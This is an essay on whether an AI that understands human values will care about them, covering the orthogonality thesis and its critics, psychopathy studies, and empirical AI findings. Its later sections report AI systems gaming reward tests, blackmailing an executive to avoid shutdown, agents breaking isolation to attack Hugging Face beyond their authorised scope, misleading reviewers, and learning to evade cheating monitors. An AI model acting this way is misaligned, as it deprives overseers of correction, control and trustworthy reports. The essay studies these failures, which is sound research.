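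Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, explained Loosemore's argument more sympathetically than most of its readers. He imagined programmers training an AI on harder and harder requests, such as putting a red block on a green one, turning off the lights, writing a sonnet, and explaining why it won't change "a summer's day" to "a spring day". Each task requires the AI to work out what the programmer means. An AI that ignored context so completely that it responded to "make people happy" by giving them dopamine would have failed much earlier in training, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

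This is a serious argument about guardians as well. A guardian would have handled thousands of ambiguous orders before anyone gave it a robot army. For example, when told to clear a building, it would have rung the fire alarm instead of demolishing the walls. By the time it was powerful enough to imprison everyone, its makers would have a long record of it doing what they meant.

Sotala still thought there was something to learn from the stories. He separated two claims that they conflate. The first is that an AI can do harm merely by not caring about something people value, as builders destroy anthills without hating ants. The second is that it is very hard to make an AI care about the right things, even when people try. He thought the stories supported the first claim but gave little support to the second.

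### The same predictions and a different choice

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summed up the usual reply to Loosemore in the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that this is easy to misread. Bensinger's genie obeys its makers by pursuing exactly the goal they gave it, but it doesn't care about the intention behind that goal.

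The standard picture of an agent shows how this is possible. The world model supplies *P*(*o* | *a*), the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*. The utility function supplies *U*(*o*), the value of that outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility,

*EU*(*a*) = Σₒ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Somebody could replace every utility with a different number, and the probabilities would stay exactly as they were.

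Suppose a guardian has found an unlicensed laboratory on the ground floor of a house. It can send the owner a warning or raid the building. For each action, it predicts how likely the owner is to comply and how likely the family upstairs is to suffer serious distress. The table shows its predictions and the expected utility of each action under three utility functions. All three give 1 point for compliance but subtract different amounts for distress.

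| Action | Chance of compliance | Chance of distress | Distress costs nothing | Distress costs 0.3 | Distress costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 70% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Raid | 95% | 80% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

An agent that counts only compliance raids the house, while one that also subtracts a full point for the family's distress sends a warning, even though the two would agree about every fact in the case, including how upset the family would be. An agent that subtracts a smaller amount does care about the family, but it still raids unless that amount is at least about 0.36 points.

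If the first agent studied the family for a year and became certain that a raid would terrify them, its scores would still be 0.70 and 0.95. That knowledge would change the scores only if terrifying families made people less likely to comply.

The same distinction answers the charge that such a machine must think itself infallible. A contributor to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of Loosemore's paper, objected that the machine Yudkowsky imagines hears the protests, believes them, and understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want. A lawyer could convince the compliance-only guardian that its makers had forgotten to mention distress, but this would not reveal any error in the guardian's calculation, since the raid would still produce the most compliance.

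In a passage that Barnett quotes, MIRI's researchers used contraception to illustrate how a system could know human values without caring about them. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't start to find contraceptives abhorrent, because understanding the process that made them doesn't make them feel a duty to it.

### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom turned the general point into the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, because he thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent whose goal is to become stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs five planets' worth of material to write its goal down can't function as an intelligent being. Apart from such cases, he argues, highly intelligent agents can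 exist with more or less any final goal, in Bostrom's sense of a goal pursued for its own sake.

Giving an agent a different goal is trivial if the agent is built on the standard picture, since anyone can swap its utility function. Armstrong accepts that many systems, including neural networks and people, have no separate utility function to swap. For those he relies partly on the variety of human motives, which include those of saints, serial killers, and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. If people can build a human-level AI at all, he thinks they can probably build one with any goal that some human being has had.

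Armstrong's examples are a problem for Loosemore, who counts the world's seven billion people as swarm relaxation systems, because some of those people are serial killers. A con artist takes in an enormous amount of context and knows exactly what his victim would want, yet still cheats him. Armstrong also lists scientists whose brilliance did not make them ethical. One of them is Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme and experimented on prisoners, and a system guarding against plagues would be looking for people like him.

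Human examples can't show what happens far above the human level, so Armstrong adds an argument about oracles. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligent oracle that accurately predicts the consequences of any action. It could be connected to an ordinary human-level AI with any goal, which would use it to predict the result of each available action and choose the one that best served that goal. The combination would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis therefore has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why it would stop predicting accurately when its owner had the wrong goal. A guardian's model of people is an oracle of this kind, limited to human behavior, and its predictions would be just as accurate if a tyrant used it.

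Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, defends the stronger claim that an agent with a strange goal need not be twisted or inefficient. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make many of them. So an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as good at making them. Similarly, a detective who earns a bonus for every arrest still knows how families feel about raids.

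Yudkowsky also explains why such an agent wouldn't reform itself. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The compliance-only guardian would refuse to be taught to care about distress for the same kind of reason. It predicts that with this training it would send a warning next time, and the chance of compliance would fall from 95 to 70 percent, which is worse by its present standards. Its excellent model of its makers would then mostly help it work out what to hide from them.

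### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so it doesn't show how often people who try to build a considerate guardian would get an indifferent one. Its defenders mostly accept this. Yudkowsky presents it as a claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" of each kind, which need not hold for every design or every way of building one. Armstrong thinks its main relevance for AI designers is as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they have to work at instilling them.

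The thesis refutes the claim that a system with an excellent model of humans is certain to behave well. It has much less force against the more modest claim that ordinary training on human requests would usually produce a system that cares about people. A pessimist who rejects that claim needs some reason to expect training to go wrong.

Sotala suggests several reasons why a system might know human values without caring about them. One is that many people behave decently only because others hold them to account, and behave differently once they have power. An AI might likewise learn to behave considerately only because people can still switch it off.

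The laboratory example shows how this could defeat Loosemore's tests. Suppose the compliance-only guardian relies on neighbours' reports, and loses 0.4 points through reduced cooperation elsewhere whenever it distresses a family. A raid is then worth 0.63 points and a warning 0.66, so it sends the warning. Anybody testing it would see a machine that spares families. Later it installs enough cameras that it loses only 0.2 points when it distresses a family. The raid is now worth 0.79 and the warning 0.68, so it begins to raid, even though neither its utility function nor its understanding of families has changed.

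Making the AI treat everything it learns as valuable in itself would be a poor solution. Sotala points out that the invention of the aeroplane forced people to redefine the ownership of land. An AI with fixed ideas about property would have kept enforcing the old definition. But an AI that treats its values only as means to something else may discard the ones that restrain it.

People may also use information about each other that a machine would lack. Sotala once spoke to someone with strong psychopathic traits who, until a rather late age, had thought crying was a strategy for getting sympathy. This person had been popular, even charismatic, and realized the mistake only when a partner was weeping in their arms. So someone can predict people well enough to charm them while being badly wrong about what they feel. A superintelligent AI would no doubt correct such a mistake eventually, but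 by then it might have settled on different values and use what it had learned to deceive people.

A machine also doesn't share people's needs. A guardian, for example, has no home that anyone could raid. Sotala discusses a suggestion that an AI might come to value cows' lives as highly as human ones much sooner than people would, because it wouldn't have to give up meat.

A system also learns facts and values differently. If a guardian wrongly predicts that a suspect will run, it discovers its mistake when he stays at home. But if it gives the family's distress too little weight, nothing it observes will reveal the error. Only its trainers can correct it, and they have to notice the problem first.

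These are reasons to be careful, but none of them gives a probability of failure. Sotala himself used to think that human values were so complicated that even a cautious, expert effort would probably fail. He became less pessimistic partly because learning algorithms had turned out to pick up complicated human concepts as a side effect of simple language tasks. By 2015 he defended only the weak claim that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts, and he thought that enough bright and careful people could probably solve the problem.

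The formula's separation of probabilities from utilities may also mislead, because a neural network doesn't store the two separately. Training a network to behave considerately may well draw on what it has learned about considerate people. This could make caring much easier to produce than the orthogonality thesis suggests, or it could produce a convincing imitation of caring. We can't tell which is more common from arguments about possible minds.

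### Would moral truth move it?

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. Some philosophers also hold that any sufficiently rational mind that understood these truths would act on them. If they are right, a guardian that kept getting more intelligent would eventually stop terrorising families, however badly its makers had worded its goals.

Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth's version, which holds that anyone who acts must regard his own freedom and well-being as necessary, and must therefore claim a right to them. Since his only ground for the claim is that he is an agent, he has to grant the same right to every other agent or contradict himself. For the compliance-only guardian, the argument could fail at the second step. The guardian needs freedom of action to do its work, but it doesn't have to claim a right to that freedom. It only has to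 predict who might try to take it away and stop them.

Even if moral realism is true, a guardian could know moral truths as it knows tax law and still be indifferent to them. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maker which takes people apart for their atoms does so because it has worked out that this would lead to more paperclips, not because it disagrees with them about the value of human life. Its behaviour is therefore not evidence about what is right, or evidence that morality is an illusion.

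A moral realist can answer that a machine which isn't moved by a moral truth hasn't really understood it. But a guardian can police the world without that understanding if it can predict what every philosopher will say about the raid and where every offender will hide. To raise a real objection to the orthogonality thesis, the realist needs to show that indifference to morality would also make the guardian worse at prediction or planning. The classic arguments about reason and morality do not show this.

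Armstrong adds that convergence on one morality would have to happen even when the designers were trying to prevent it. A government that wanted a ruthless guardian would do everything it could to keep the machine from developing a conscience, and every such attempt would have to fail. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to stop working because people will die. It is hard to say how intelligent a weapon would have to be before it refused to kill, and the AI Nanny, which Goertzel meant to keep only mildly superhuman, might never be that intelligent.

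### Two meanings of intelligence

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that AI may become so intelligent that people lose control of it. They think this requires general intelligence, which would include the ability to think about which goals are worth having. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they think is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

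Yudkowsky discusses philosophers who similarly define intelligence to include reasonable goals. He answers that the definition makes no practical difference, because a system that can build shells of solar collectors around stars has that power whatever people call it. The argument from policing can do without the word "intelligence", since finding violations, predicting offenders and out-planning rivals all depend on skill at finding ways to achieve a goal.

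But Müller and Cannon also ask whether skill at finding means could ever be enough by itself to outwit all of humanity, and a change of vocabulary can't settle that question. Armstrong quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The joke works because a chess program can't think about hunger, but a guardian could, and it would also be able to ask whether compliance was a sensible thing to care about.

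The outcome depends on how the guardian would judge the answer. If it compares goals by how much compliance each would produce, it will always choose its present goal. People seem to be different, since they sometimes abandon an ambition after thinking about it, but they usually care about several things and use some of them to criticise the others. A guardian with a single explicit goal would have no other goal to judge it by, while one with many loosely connected aims might change its mind as people do, for better or worse.

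### Nobody builds random minds

Goertzel made a more practical objection in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (MIRI was formerly called the Singularity Institute). He reconstructed the case for expecting disaster from any advanced AI that lacks a proof of safety. One premise is that such an AI would probably resemble the vast majority of possible minds, which lack anything as specific as human values. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises because engineers choose a design they understand and then teach it, rather than picking a mind at random.

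*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses a superintelligence that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards, since both men defined intelligence as skill in achieving goals, whatever the goals were. Goertzel admitted that he used such a definition in his own work but doubted that it was complete. He suggested that a highly intelligent system that interacted freely with the world and could revise its goals from experience would be very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse goal. He had no rigorous argument for this, and he complained that the other side had none either.

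He was right that nobody samples minds at random, and we can infer little from the number of possible minds about the ones people will build. But a bizarre goal is a less realistic danger than competent people giving a guardian a goal that is close to the right one but still harmful. Somebody might deliberately build the guardian that counts only compliance, because compliance is easy to measure, unlike distress. Robodebt's designers also preferred a figure that was easy to compute.

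Goertzel's suggestion about revisable goals also doesn't help his own Nanny, which has a strong inhibition against changing its goals. If its makers get a goal wrong, the inhibition will preserve the mistake. Without the inhibition, the Nanny might gradually lose a stupid goal through experience, but it might equally lose a good one. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano saw a significant chance that only some goals would be stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them.

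### A goal that refers to the system's own knowledge

In the laboratory example, knowledge of people's values made no difference because the utility function made no use of it. The makers could change that by telling the guardian to subtract for distress the amount that it estimates they would want subtracted. Suppose its best estimate is initially 0.2. The raid is worth 0.79 and the warning 0.68, so it raids. Then it reads some novels, listens to complaints, and revises its estimate to 1. The warning is now worth 0.60 and the raid 0.15, so it sends the warning. Its goal of doing what its makers would want has not changed. For this guardian, unlike the first one, a better model of humans leads to better behaviour.

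Loosemore had something like this in mind when he proposed "checking code", a part of the program that compares the AI's goals with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered the idea and thought it extremely good but not sufficient, because an AI whose goal is to make the programmers satisfied with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this absurd and asked why an AI that has to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before checking.

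Whether requiring human approval restrains an AI depends on how the requirement works. Loosemore is right that an AI rewarded for approval differs from one that may not act without it. The first has a reason to manufacture approval. The second can't alter the programmers' brains to get approval, because that is also an action, but it can still look for ways to satisfy the letter of the rule. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever future its user describes. It has a Regret Button and avoids any future in which the user presses it. When the user sees his wish going horribly wrong and reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him before he can press it.

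The makers also have to build the reference to their wishes into the AI correctly and early. In the passages that Barnett quotes, Bensinger considers telling an early AI to become friendly once it is clever enough to understand what "friendly" means. He objects that somebody has to code this instruction before the AI understands it. The programmers' rough description will keep controlling the AI long after it has learned enough to see what was wrong with the description. They need the correct description before they build a superintelligence that could give it to them.

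Bensinger assumed that an AI would learn to understand people late, but language models learned this early. Barnett quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who admits that neither of them expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. So the makers of a guardian don't have to define "distress" in code. They can use a system that already knows what the word means and is not yet powerful enough to resist them.

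Barnett builds his case on this. He agrees that MIRI never expected AI to have trouble understanding human values. But he argues that its members described two further problems and thought that both were hard:

1. Writing down a function that says how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person's judgement.
2. Getting an AI to care about maximising that function.

One of Barnett's examples is Yudkowsky's story of a man who wants the Outcome Pump to save his mother from a burning building. He wishes for her to be far from the building's centre but forgets to say that he wants her alive and unhurt. Another is Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which MIRI's Nate Soares used in a talk. The broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Barnett claims that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome, such as a flooded room,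 was good and usually get a sensible answer.

Barnett cares most about whether people can access a system's knowledge of human values. A system that merely understands those values might lie about them or say nothing, whereas people can build a function that answers whenever somebody asks into another machine. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he leaves open the problem of making a system care. Soares remembered the old debate differently. He recalled people arguing that an AI could obviously learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

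Whoever is right about the history, a judge of ordinary human quality may not be good enough for a machine guardian that searches for the plan the judge likes best. Suppose half of all possible plans are terrible, and the judge mistakenly gives its highest marks to one terrible plan in a thousand. If the guardian considers ten plans, the chance that a terrible one fools the judge is about half a percent. If it considers a million, the same error rate gives top marks to about 500 terrible plans. If no good plan scores as high, the guardian will choose one of those 500.

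A limited guardian has an advantage here over a sovereign. If people or simple rules restrict it to a few familiar actions, such as a letter, an inspection or a raid, it has little chance to find a plan that exploits the judge's errors. Its makers could also use the judge only to reject plans, so the guardian gains nothing from a high score. They could keep the judge in a separate system and test it on thousands of old police cases before giving the guardian any power.

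People also disagree about which values the judge should assess. Barnett means the values people express when asked. Others mean what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which nobody can look up in a language model. A guardian can rely on expressed values for most of its work, since it can tell that families dislike raids without knowing what they would want after more thought. A sovereign would need that deeper knowledge more than a guardian would.

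So a system's knowledge of people can help a lot with wording a guardian's goals, the problem Loosemore's opponents used to illustrate with genies and brooms. But that knowledge alone doesn't make the guardian act on the judge's assessments. If training has produced a guardian that follows the judge only because its makers are watching, it will agree with the judge's whole assessment of the family upstairs, then raid the house once it no longer needs anyone's approval.

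## Cases in which knowing and caring come apart

A guardian that fully understands a family's distress and raids the house anyway is imaginary, but psychologists have studied people who seem to have a similar fault. Since 2025, researchers have also found AI systems that say an action is wrong and then do it.

Such a case has at least two possible explanations. A driver who knows there is a school round the corner may speed past it because he doesn't mind frightening children, or because he is distracted by thoughts of his mortgage. A warning sign should slow the distracted driver but not the callous one. So if a reminder changes what somebody does, he had probably failed to apply what he knew. If he takes it in and carries on, he cares too little, or cares more about something else. This test can fail, because a callous driver may also slow down if he thinks the sign means there is a speed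 camera.

### Psychopaths and moral dilemmas

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation, a lack of guilt, and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, asked psychopaths to judge dilemmas in which somebody could do more good overall by harming a person. They compared the answers with those of healthy people and of delinquents who weren't psychopaths. The psychopaths' judgements followed the same pattern as those of the other two groups. All three groups thought it less permissible to cause harm by physical contact, such as pushing a man off a bridge, than at a distance.

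Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it. The comparison group complicates this a little, because the other delinquents also judged the dilemmas normally and had still broken the law. Psychopaths also tend to do badly when asked to separate moral rules from conventions. Most people think hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because the teacher forbids it. Someone who can't see that difference may not fully understand morality.

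Later studies disagree about the dilemmas. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists four studies in which psychopathy made no difference and three in which it was associated with a greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save many. In its own results, high levels of psychopathic traits changed what people would choose to do but not what they judged acceptable.

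Small samples make a finding of no difference hard to interpret. With 15 people in each of two groups, a study would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in four. Combining studies helps. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. But the paper's own study of 60 offenders found that different components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions, so a small overall relationship could hide larger effects that cancel each other out.

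An offender may also say what he thinks the psychologist wants to hear. To do that he has to know what other people consider right, so even insincere answers are evidence of that knowledge. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that tried to separate this knowledge from personal standards. Some participants said whether they found an action acceptable themselves, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differed somewhat from others in both their knowledge and their standards, so it is probably too simple to say that they know what others consider right but don't care.

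Psychologists often explain the pattern by dividing empathy into two kinds. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what somebody else thinks or feels. Affective empathy is an emotional response to those thoughts or feelings, such as feeling upset because a friend is upset. *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* notes that researchers often regard psychopaths' ability to infer other people's mental states as intact. According to *Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior*, they lack affective empathy.

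A guardian needs something like cognitive empathy to predict how a family will react to a raid. Evidence from humans makes it plausible that this ability can exist without much concern for the family. But we can't infer from it how often a machine would have the ability without the concern, because a machine doesn't have human emotions to lose.

### Models that know they are cheating

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives them programming tasks that software scores automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that several models had begun to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. Simpler systems were already known to do this. One program went round in circles collecting points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, but it did not understand what a race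 was.

The newer models did understand their tasks. Most of the examples came from o3, an OpenAI model. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of runs on a broader set. The rate may have been higher on the research tasks because they let the model see the whole scoring program. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for a high score, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way.

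After o3 produced one of its cheating plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so part of its behaviour may have come from misunderstanding. The answers show that o3 could recognise a plan as cheating when asked afterwards, but it might not have made that judgement while planning.

METR's next experiment, which was closer to the warning sign, ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several instructions added to the prompt. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made hardly any difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 percent,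 but it is clearly not close to zero. In separate tests, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often cheated when told not to, and that it did so more often than four other models did.

These results count against simple forgetfulness. They don't show that o3 would cheat a real scientist, because METR thought the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived. METR suggests that o3 cheated because the tasks resemble the exercises developers use in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A model can learn what users want from one part of its training and learn from another part to put high scores first.

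### Naming the objection and going ahead

In 2025 Anthropic tested a more serious kind of misconduct. In one of its fictional scenarios, an AI reading a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and two other models did so in 80 percent. Anthropic tested 16 models, and its *Agentic misalignment* reports that models from every major developer included behaved harmfully even though they acknowledged the ethical constraints.

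*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of this reasoning. One model wrote that the blackmail was "an ethical gray area" but that its main instruction was to serve American interests, which it couldn't do after being shut down. Its reasoning included the ethical objection, and it behaved as if its utility function gave the harm to the executive some weight, but not enough to deter it from blackmail.

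Kutasov and colleagues think the model may instead have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Changing the name couldn't have changed what the model knew about sabotage. Its training seems to have tied good conduct partly to the Claude character, and it made less use of what it had learned when it played another character. This looks more like a failure to apply knowledge than settled indifference, although the model still sabotaged research quite often under its own name.

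The written reasoning doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model, like a person, can give a respectable justification that had little to do with its choice. The scenarios were also designed to make harm the obvious way to succeed, so the 96 percent figure is almost no evidence of how often an AI would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. In a 2026 follow-up that simulated a wider range of jobs, Anthropic found models altering records, hiding a code change, and mislabelling a transcript.

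### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was running a large computer security test, hundreds of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

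Each agent was instructed to break into a particular test program through one specified weakness and told that any other method would fail. Using the specified weakness was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get credit for tasks they couldn't do.

The agents often knew the attack was outside their authority. Wijk and colleagues searched 10 to 30 transcripts and found many statements in which agents described their own or others' behaviour as unintended, but none in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

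Ethical concerns sometimes changed what the agents did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another carried on with the attack but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private data set, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. The agent in AISI's test that invented false identities had shown no such concern. But these were exceptions. Only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

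Some of the agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help other agents, so they did not care only about their scores. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this behavior. Their consideration for one another did very little to help Hugging Face. A guardian made of many cooperating systems could have the same fault, with its systems loyal to one another but not to the public.

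The investigation has several weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model were about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators found errors in its work, thought it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Most of the other agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Ignorance is still unlikely to explain what the directly quoted agents did, because they had stated the relevant limit and found a reason to ignore it.

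### A small lesson with large effects

A model's behavior can also change broadly without any obvious change in its knowledge of people. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave people, to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this change emergent misalignment.

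Training on examples of bad code probably didn't remove the model's knowledge that people object to slavery. It seems to have changed how the model used that knowledge. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. This training didn't produce the hostile answers. The bad faith implied by the original examples, rather than the code itself, apparently spread to other subjects.

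This fits the suspicion that a neural network doesn't store its facts and values separately. It would be alarming for a guardian's makers, since training the machine to count only compliance might affect how it treats people in other situations. But if a few thousand examples of bad faith can change its behavior more broadly, examples of good faith might too.

### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of test, where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research, or frame a person for a crime. They then trained versions of the model on different material and repeated the measurements. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

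| Training material | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 3 million | 19% |

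Examples of good behaviour without the reasons achieved little, even though they closely resembled the tests. The advice resembled the tests much less, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it, yet it matched the effect of 28 times as much text about an AI resisting temptation.

The model already knew the objection to blackmail, so the explanations probably helped mainly by making the lesson less ambiguous. If an assistant declines to blackmail an executive and gives no reason, the example fits many rules, including "leave this executive alone" and "don't get caught". If it also explains that coercing people is wrong even when its own survival is at stake, most of those rules no longer fit. Only a system that understands the explanation can learn from it this way, so better understanding probably makes good conduct easier to produce with this kind of training.

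Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how its Claude models should behave, along with stories about admirable AI characters. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Across their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less. Knowing the principles may have led the models to follow them, but models with better recall had generally been trained on more of the documents, which could explain both the better recall and the lower blackmail rate.

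The trained models didn't always adopt the values they had learned about. They gave answers closer to the constitution when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". This gap is a small but direct measurement of the difference between reporting values and claiming them.

Anthropic was testing its own products with its own evaluations. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, so o3's main fault may need a different fix. They also warn against training on situations that closely resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned from the more general material.

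### AI systems that improve other AI systems

A capable AI might also use its understanding to correct another AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, power-seeking, and sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them, and reading one another's results.

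For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method got zero if there was even one test on which it brought no improvement. This made it harder to succeed by learning the peculiarities of a single test. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements were far from complete. In the sycophancy runs Chen and colleagues used to compare versions of their system, the full version achieved 23 to 29 percent of the possible improvement.

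The researchers could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 74 percent of the methods they proposed used text that the faulty model had written itself. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the model on its own answers from occasions when it hadn't given way to the user. The model could already produce the right answer, and the training built on that ability to get it to do so under pressure. Sycophancy therefore seems better described as a failure to apply knowledge than as a lack of it.

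The methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. The comparison favoured the AI because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training material for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, while the released model scored 72 percent. However, the early version had already had some training in good conduct, and Sonnet 5 had chosen the material by repeatedly running the same audit. The small number of examples is therefore only limited evidence that a model that understands a great deal needs little instruction in how to behave.

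An AI can be good at teaching honesty and still be dishonest about how it plans to do so. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan it knew the rules forbade. None of the 39 became a reported method.

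Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about work that is hard to check, where an AI's research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This could happen even if the AI had no wish to deceive anyone. A guardian's makers would have test results for blackmail and sycophancy, but there is no established test for whether the guardian would still treat people decently after 50 years in control of the police.

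Greater understanding could also undermine the training. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR reports that OpenAI has seen this happen. A model that understands the monitor well has more ways to evade it, and the understanding that lets the model learn from an explanation of why cheating is wrong would also help it work out which kinds of cheating nobody will see.
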